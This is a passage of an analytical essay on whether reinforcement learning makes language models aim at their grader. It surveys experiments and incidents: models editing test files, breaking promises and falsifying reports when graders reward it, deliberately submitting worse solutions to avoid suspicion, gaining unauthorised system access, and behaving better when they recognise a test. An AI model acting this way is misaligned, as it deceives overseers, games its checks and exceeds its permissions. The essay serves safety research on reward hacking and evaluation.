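Premise 5 is about what the model aims at. In the admin exercise, where a function has to return the names of certain users, there are at least three possible aims. The first is what the user wants, which is the right names as stored. The second is what the scoring rule rewards, which is passing the tests. The third is the *recorded reward*, the number that the training algorithm eventually reads.

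The scoring rule and the recorded reward are easy to confuse because they nearly always agree. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the scoring program as an ordinary object that turns information about the world into a number. An agent that seeks a high number may have an incentive to tamper with the program or its output. In the admin exercise, a model that overwrote the score file would change the recorded reward without passing any more tests.

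| Situation | Aiming at what the user wants | Aiming at what the rule pays for | Aiming at the recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are correct and the score file is protected | Return the names as stored | Return the names as stored | Return the names as stored |
| One visible test wrongly expects capitals, and the score file is protected | Return the names as stored and point out the faulty test | Return capitals | Return capitals |
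| Tests are correct but too hard to pass in full, and the model can edit the score file | Submit a partial solution and explain what is missing | Submit the solution that passes the most tests | Overwrite the file with a full score |

If every training task looks like the first row, all three aims produce the same actions, scores and updates. All three policies are Bayes-optimal, so we can't infer a policy's aim from its optimality. Richens and colleagues note a similar difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour: even someone who knows the optimal policy can fully determine the reward only by seeing that policy in several environments.

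The second row separates the user's aim from the scoring rule and the record, and only the third separates the scoring rule from the record. A developer who keeps score files out of reach during training therefore never rewards overwriting them. This doesn't guarantee that a model would leave an unprotected file alone later, because training never penalised aiming at the record either.

### When the grader makes mistakes during training

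A faulty grader doesn't automatically favour grader-seeking, because the model can benefit only from mistakes it can predict. Suppose 5% of the test suites in training wrongly require names in capitals. If nothing distinguishes the faulty suites from the rest, returning the names as stored passes 95% of the time and returning them in capitals passes 5%. Returning them as stored is therefore still optimal, and the mistakes only add noise.

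If a visible test shows which suites are faulty, a model that copies the test passes every time, so the honest policy, which scores 95%, is no longer optimal. More capable models should be able to predict more of a grader's mistakes, so tasks that reward honesty in a weak model can penalise it in a strong one.

Even then, grader-seeking is only one of the policies that score 100%. A narrow habit of copying the capitalisation in visible tests would also score 100%, and so would the helpful model that takes the tests as evidence of the user's wishes. If the user wrote that the tests were out of date but the grader would run them anyway, the helpful model would return the names as stored, while the grader-seeking model would return capitals. If training contained only the original mistake, it would give no reason to prefer one policy over another.

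The more varied the graders' mistakes are, the fewer ways there are to score well on all the tasks. A habit of copying capitals is useless when a human rater prefers long answers, and treating the tests as the user's wishes doesn't help when a reward model gives higher scores to confident language. Each new predictable mistake requires another habit, whereas a model that works out what each grader will reward can handle all of them. The argument for premise 5 is most convincing here, but it depends on variety in the *mistakes*, and a developer can vary the tasks enormously without varying the mistakes.

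### An agent that interferes with its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would pursue the recorded reward even if training never let it alter the record. They analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. If its designers send a large reward to indicate that they are pleased with something, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

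The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera read. Both explanations fit all its experience equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

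The agent can settle the question by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If it receives the number on the paper, only the camera explanation remains possible, and from then on it tries to control what the camera sees. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and 100 readings remain. Holding up a 1 would gain 0.4 points per reading if the camera explanation is right and change nothing if it is wrong. The expected gain is $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 0.4$ points, so the test is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.4 points' worth of effort.

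This is premise 2 with a larger set of possible rules, one of which is "maximise the recorded number". The conclusion assumes that the agent plans ahead, is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its reward arises, and isn't strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent loses little by running the test and is able to interfere.

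The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about bias. Both explanations predict the same behaviour throughout ordinary training, so their probabilities depend on which one the learning process favours. The example shows that this bias would have to be very strong if many readings remain. A language model usually has no more rewards to come in its episode and never sees its score in the text, so it can't run this test or benefit from the result. Whether its goals would reach beyond one episode is a separate open question.

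Critics also object that an agent can understand where reward comes from without wanting it. Someone playing a video game may learn from the points what counts as playing well, yet have no interest in points gained by cheating. This player uses reward as information without changing their other aims. Defenders reply that if an agent refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, its deeper reasons don't affect what it will do. That reply works while cheating is impossible, but once cheating is possible, this player and a reward maximiser would act differently. Defenders are therefore assuming that the agent lets reward define its goal, which is close to what premise 5 has to establish.

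### Planning ahead and treating the grader as part of the world

A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *Physics of RL*. A commenter described an agent trained to improve someone's health, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and asked which kinds of failure the essay was about. The author replied that the essay distinguishes taking actions that happen to lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. The author made no claim about whether a model would think of reward as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights or as a number in memory.

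The commenter replied that this conflates two distinctions. One is whether an agent plans ahead, and the other is whether it takes the grading process as fixed or treats it as another part of the world that it can change. All four combinations are possible.

| | Takes the grading process as fixed | Treats the grading process as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Works out that forcing the user to exercise endlessly would score best, and prepares to do it | Works out how to take control of its reward signal and protect it from interference |
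| Doesn't plan ahead | Puts a little pressure on the user by chance, and training strengthens this into a habit | Alters its reward a little by chance, and training strengthens this into a habit |

The commenter's distinction is useful because the Bayes-optimality argument mostly concerns the left column. Its optimal policy acts under uncertainty about the scoring rule but can't change the rule. Such a model might learn a lot about its graders and exploit their mistakes without ever considering the score file. Getting to the right column requires either an argument like Cohen and colleagues' or a training environment in which the model can affect its reward. The bottom right cell also shows that tampering doesn't require a representation of the grader. Chance and reinforcement may be enough to produce it if the training environment leaves the score file unprotected.

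### Where learned goals lead in new situations

A policy may also aim at none of the three targets. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. It had scored well in training without pursuing the coin, the scoring rule or the reward. Højmark and colleagues cite this as an example of getting the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

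Developers could correct this agent by training it on levels with the coin in different places, since running right would then lose reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that the same remedy may fail against grader-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on any task the developer adds, so training can't penalise it. This is a serious difference between grader-seeking and most other unintended aims. It explains why grader-seeking would be hard to remove, but not why it would appear in the first place. As long as the grader is accurate, training on more tasks wouldn't penalise a model that wants to do what the user asked either.

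Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more systematically how goals carry over. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze, and then trained copies of them to reach a different object. This gave 108 agents with different training histories. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

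Nothing in training determined what the agents should do when faced with two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. In about 90% of pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, its value grew, and the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature less.

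They explain much of this with a simple formula. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among the object's features. Suppose the level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1/2 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 1/2, so training on it adds only 1/4 each to red and diamond. If the second goal had been a black diamond, diamond would have reached 1/2.

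If the same formula applied to a long series of tasks that all share one feature, that feature would end up with nearly all the value. After $N$ tasks, the shared feature would have a value of $1 - 2^{-N}$ and the feature unique to the last task would have $2^{-N}$. After five tasks, these are about 0.97 and 0.03. The grader's approval is common to every rewarded action, but so is doing what the user asked, wherever the grader is accurate, so this result doesn't by itself support the proponents. If a model started with a value of 0.8 for doing what the user asked and 0 for the grader's approval, training on actions that had both features would bring the values to 0.9 and 0.1. If the starting values were swapped, the final values would be swapped too.

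These maze experiments differ greatly from language model training. Brown and Young used one small type of network, at most two stages of training and one run per training history, and their agents could not reason about being trained. A version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted choices nearly as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests. Even so, their results are evidence against inferring an agent's aims from the reward in its latest round of training. What the agent valued before that round and which features were easiest to learn also influenced what it pursued in situations that training had left open.

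## Evidence from language models trained with reinforcement learning

The most direct test of premise 5 is to change what a language model believes about its grader and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one OpenAI training run, the model's behaviour became more sensitive to these beliefs as reinforcement learning went on, which is also some evidence for premise 3. An attempt to replicate the finding in an open model showed no such effect.

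### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A grader-seeking model and a helpful one write the same code as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by inventing facts about who prefers which style. They picked three choices in Python code that have no right answer: whether to build lists with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an ordinary loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to recover from errors or stop at once.

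They then trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as fake news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use comprehensions,

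$$\text{grader gap} = R_1 - R_2.$$

The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader and negative for one that follows users. It is zero for a model that just has a general tendency to use comprehensions, because that model uses them equally often in both copies. It is also zero for a model that relies on memorised answers, because the documents contain no tasks or solutions. A large positive gap therefore means that a belief about the grader, learned from a fake news article, affects how the model writes code, which also supports premise 4.

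Each copy has to learn two opposing preferences because models tend to treat different parties as if they agree. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it used comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on documents describing the grader's preferences, because capable models become suspicious when the prompt states them. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test. Each set of preferences took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, and each copy was trained on two sets. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, because if they had shown AI models following those preferences, the copies could have imitated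 those models without caring about the grader.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users.

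The method did less well on three longer sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame the training of that version, partly because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they modified it. They also note that training moved the model in the intended direction. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the sign of a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

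### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation that they expected to matter little in coding. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

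On average across the 14 sets, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three parties. Gaps among those three stayed near zero and changed much less. The increase was clear and almost steady on the short Python exercises and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on two other sets, one about moral dilemmas and one of realistic programming exercises, where the change for some pairs was uncertain or slightly negative.

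The researchers measure these gaps in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. This also makes it easier to see what the flat comparisons establish. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of using comprehensions by $w_G$ in whichever direction the grader favours, and the users' preference shifts them by $w_U$. The gap is then

$$\Delta = 2(w_G - w_U).$$

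The gap between the grader's influence and users' influence can grow because the grader gains influence or because users lose it. If users, the leadership and the EU regulation all lost the same amount of influence, the gaps between them would stay flat while the grader's lead over each of them grew. The grader's lead over the EU regulation did grow, which helps to rule out this explanation if the regulation had almost no influence to lose.

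A later checkpoint might also act more strongly on everything it read in the documents. If every influence doubled, a gap of 0.5 would become 1 but a gap of 0.05 would become only 0.1, so the flat comparisons would still look flat. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation, and also whether longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall the documents. They found that none of the alternatives they examined adequately explained the trend.

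### Broken promises and falsified reports

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks, because quotation marks are harmless. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model then gets a coding task that it can't finish without a certain file-editing tool, and it has to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

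| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts can't explain the contrast between the two checkpoints. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and a model committed to keeping promises would have kept them in both cases. In one transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats lying as a serious failure, predicted that an honest answer would fail the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

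After reading that the grader rewards finishing, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before. Those documents did not teach it to break promises, but the belief that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from doing so. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty. If this effect is equal in both copies of the model, it largely cancels out when they are compared, but it makes each copy's rate hard to interpret.

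The result was similar in a second task, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The difference was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

These results are the best evidence that a production training run can make a model grader-seeking in the sense of premise 5. They concern what the rule rewards and don't show whether the model would tamper with its recorded reward or why it follows the grader. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning took the view that nobody can tell what kind of model o3 is. The researcher recalled that people often dismissed it as "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", Carlsmith's term for a model that wants only a high score on its current task.

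Users never received these checkpoints, and the released o3 had further training. The same researcher thought the biggest open question was how much of the reasoning about reward this later training had removed and how much it had only hidden, but was confident that some of it remained.

### Training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Redwood accepted any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues then compared each cheating model with its original version on the short Python exercises.

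For comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The cheating models generally had larger gaps on the other sets of tasks too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-keeping task. The documents were all about OpenAI, so they may have been less relevant to Kimi K2.5, which comes from a different company.

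This comparison has an advantage over the o3 checkpoints because the researchers could measure the same model with and without the training. The documents also never mention editing test files. If the models had learned only to edit tests, we would not expect a grader's preference for comprehensions to affect their behavior.

In theory, general grader-seeking is worthwhile only if graders make varied mistakes. Here, rewarding a single kind of cheating raised the gap sharply in one model and slightly in another. Varied mistakes may therefore be less necessary than the mathematics suggests, at least for a model that already tended towards grader-seeking. But this training rewarded cheating openly and often, so it doesn't show what happens when developers check their tests and catch most exploits.

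### The attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 as part of an AI safety training course. Olmo 3 is suitable because its developers published every stage of its training along with the data, as Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes. vigji used the same kind of synthetic documents on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

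Scale is one possible reason for the difference. The Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and Højmark and colleagues expect grader-seeking to emerge more easily in models that understand their own situation better. Olmo 3 was also trained with much less computing power than a leading laboratory's model would be. If scale is the explanation, the result is compatible with the proponents' argument that *stronger* training produces grader-seeking. It would still count against the idea that any model trained on several kinds of graded task will become grader-seeking.

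A lack of variety is a less convincing explanation. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a set of notes on the training method, describes Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as covering mathematics, coding and following instructions, with a different automatic checker for each, so there is at least some variety in the scoring rules. But a model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a coding exercise, so it could learn separate habits for each without inferring which rule applies. OpenAI has not published the mix of tasks in the o3 run, so the variety in the two runs can't be compared.

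The method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model isn't grader-seeking or that the documents didn't work. vigji trained adapters (small sets of extra weights), while the o3 experiments changed all of the model's weights. This difference probably matters little, because Højmark and colleagues found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

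Researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Such remarks are rare in pretraining, at about 1%. They become much more common when the model trains on worked examples, drop sharply when it trains on people's preferences between answers, and rise again during reinforcement learning.

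Together, the two Olmo studies suggest that a model can become more likely to notice tests without becoming more likely to side with the grader. This fits the distinction between inferring a score and acting on it. But the studies used different Olmo checkpoints and tasks, so they don't prove that both things are true of one model.

vigji's result deserves less weight than the o3 result as a measurement, because one person did the work during a course and a null result from this method is hard to interpret. It deserves a good deal of weight as a warning against generalising. The evidence that grader-seeking rises during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge.

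### Models that think about graders unprompted

Some models consider, unprompted, how they will be graded. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that reasoning about graders and oversight became more common over the same o3 run.

In tests designed to bring out grader-seeking, the o3 checkpoints openly reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in some cases they did so without mentioning it. Both early and late checkpoints also searched for the grading script in up to a third of attempts. These rates would presumably be lower in everyday coding.

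The two checkpoints differed by only two or three points on these measures, although the later one's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Counting a model's remarks about graders is therefore a poor substitute for changing its beliefs about the grader and observing how it behaves, since a model may mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

Højmark and colleagues summarise similar observations from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with new models. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Mythos Preview once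 gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The result for Claude Fable 5 is the most useful for premise 4. Anthropic found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is evidence that the model uses the representation. The belief-state experiments did not provide such evidence. The drop in reward is weaker evidence than the change in behaviour, because interfering with a network can also make it worse at its tasks.

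Premise 4 is therefore fairly well supported for the strongest models. They represent graders, and at least one uses that representation. This evidence doesn't show that they need the representation to score well, or that they would favor the grader over a user if the two conflicted.

### Whether cheating spreads beyond the tests

If a model has learned to work out what each grader rewards, it should be able to exploit a grader unlike any it trained on. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems built to test this, with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker. The exploits range from trivial, such as inserting a particular phrase as a comment, to hard, such as altering the inputs from which the checker calculates the expected answers. Every problem description contains hints from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit, so the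 scoring rule is partly hidden in the sense of premise 1.

After fine-tuning, gpt-oss models became significantly better at exploits they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat. A model that had only memorized known exploits could not do this, so the finding supports the idea that models learn a general skill of inferring faulty rules. But a model that uses this skill when the prompt asks it to cheat is just following instructions, so only the cases without such a request bear on premise 5.

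Other researchers have asked whether cheating on tests leads to bad behaviour unrelated to tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* compares several of these studies. The strongest result came from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They taught a model about exploits through synthetic documents, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. Three measures reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

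Results on open models have been weaker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some wider misalignment, including in an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, and more of it when the model reasoned about the exploit. The comparison of earlier studies found cheating without egregious misalignment when it used reinforcement learning alone. The synthetic documents may therefore have caused part of Anthropic's result.

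These experiments fit premise 5 poorly, though they are often cited as evidence for the danger of grader-seeking. A model that sabotages its user's work when there is no reward for doing so isn't following a grader. It may have learned from its own cheating that it is the kind of system that behaves badly. If so, faulty graders are dangerous for a reason that the Bayes-optimality argument doesn't cover. One of the successful remedies was more *varied* safety training.

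Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder still to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the evaluation environment had given them internet access. In a later assessment of its models' security incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, and has renewed its efforts to remove training environments that reward bad behaviour. It also says that reducing cheating in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

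Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a stronger conclusion from a different incident, in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. The premise is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model determined to complete its assigned task, and indifferent to how it was graded, might have done the same thing. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to give the model the same task and change only its beliefs about the grading.

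OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. So from one model to the next, OpenAI was able to greatly reduce the visible effects of whatever tendency caused the incident.

### When less cheating is hard to interpret

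*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier models. This looks like evidence against premise 5, since the newer models have presumably had more reinforcement learning.

A lower cheating rate is weaker evidence against grader-seeking than it appears, because a model can be grader-seeking without cheating. Meinke gives the example of a model that sees how to hard-code the answers to some unit tests, reasons that another grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. That model is still grader-seeking, because it avoids cheating only to satisfy the other grader. Better graders would make this behaviour more common and reduce cheating without changing the model's goal.

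A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that this possibility is real. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

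On a larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, while the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The model also exploited known flaws in the grading of a separate task, and peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

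The drop from 34% to 7% shows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks someone is measuring it. It doesn't settle whether the model wants to please whoever is measuring, because the extra sentence might also have made clear that the user cared about an honest attempt, and a helpful model would respond to that in the same way. Højmark and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by setting the grader against another party. peralice tested one sentence in one environment over a couple of days, and chose that sentence because it seemed the most telling of several.

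The same problem affects GPT-6 Astra's perfect result. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it is being evaluated, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that this awareness limits what its tests can show. Some or all of Astra's good behaviour may be genuine, but tests that the model recognises can't show how much.

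### Training that rewards good behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen honest behaviour well beyond the tasks used in training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved models on several other measures of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with the open model gpt-oss-20b, using 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved in subject areas it hadn't trained on and became harder to corrupt with requests to play a malicious character. Two other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

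This supports the idea that honest habits can be as general as score reasoning. But the graders rewarded good behaviour and the tests measured it, so a capable grader-seeking model would also have improved. The improvement when the model plays a malicious character is somewhat better evidence, because the prompt discourages the behaviour that training rewarded.

### Variety with the amount of training held fixed

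None of these studies tests whether *more varied* training makes grader-seeking more likely, the claim on which the Bayes-optimality argument depends. The later o3 checkpoints had received more training than the earlier ones and had probably met more kinds of task, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of additional training. Redwood Research's models differed from the originals because they had been trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The Olmo comparison was between the same model with and without reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's framework predicts that variety matters even when computing power stays the same, but a direct test would have to change only the variety.

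EleutherAI's problems would make such a test fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train separate copies of one model on 1, 5 or 20 kinds of exploitable checker, each with the same number of episodes and the same share of exploitable tasks. They could then measure each copy's grader gap with synthetic documents that mention neither the problems nor the exploits. They would need several copies at each level of variety, because chance in the first few updates can determine which habit a copy learns.

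A second group of copies should train on increasingly varied programming problems while the grader keeps the same single flaw. If the grader gap grew only in the first group, developers could safely keep adding new kinds of task as long as their graders' mistakes stayed few and similar. If it grew in both groups, task variety would itself be a risk that correcting the graders would not fully remove.
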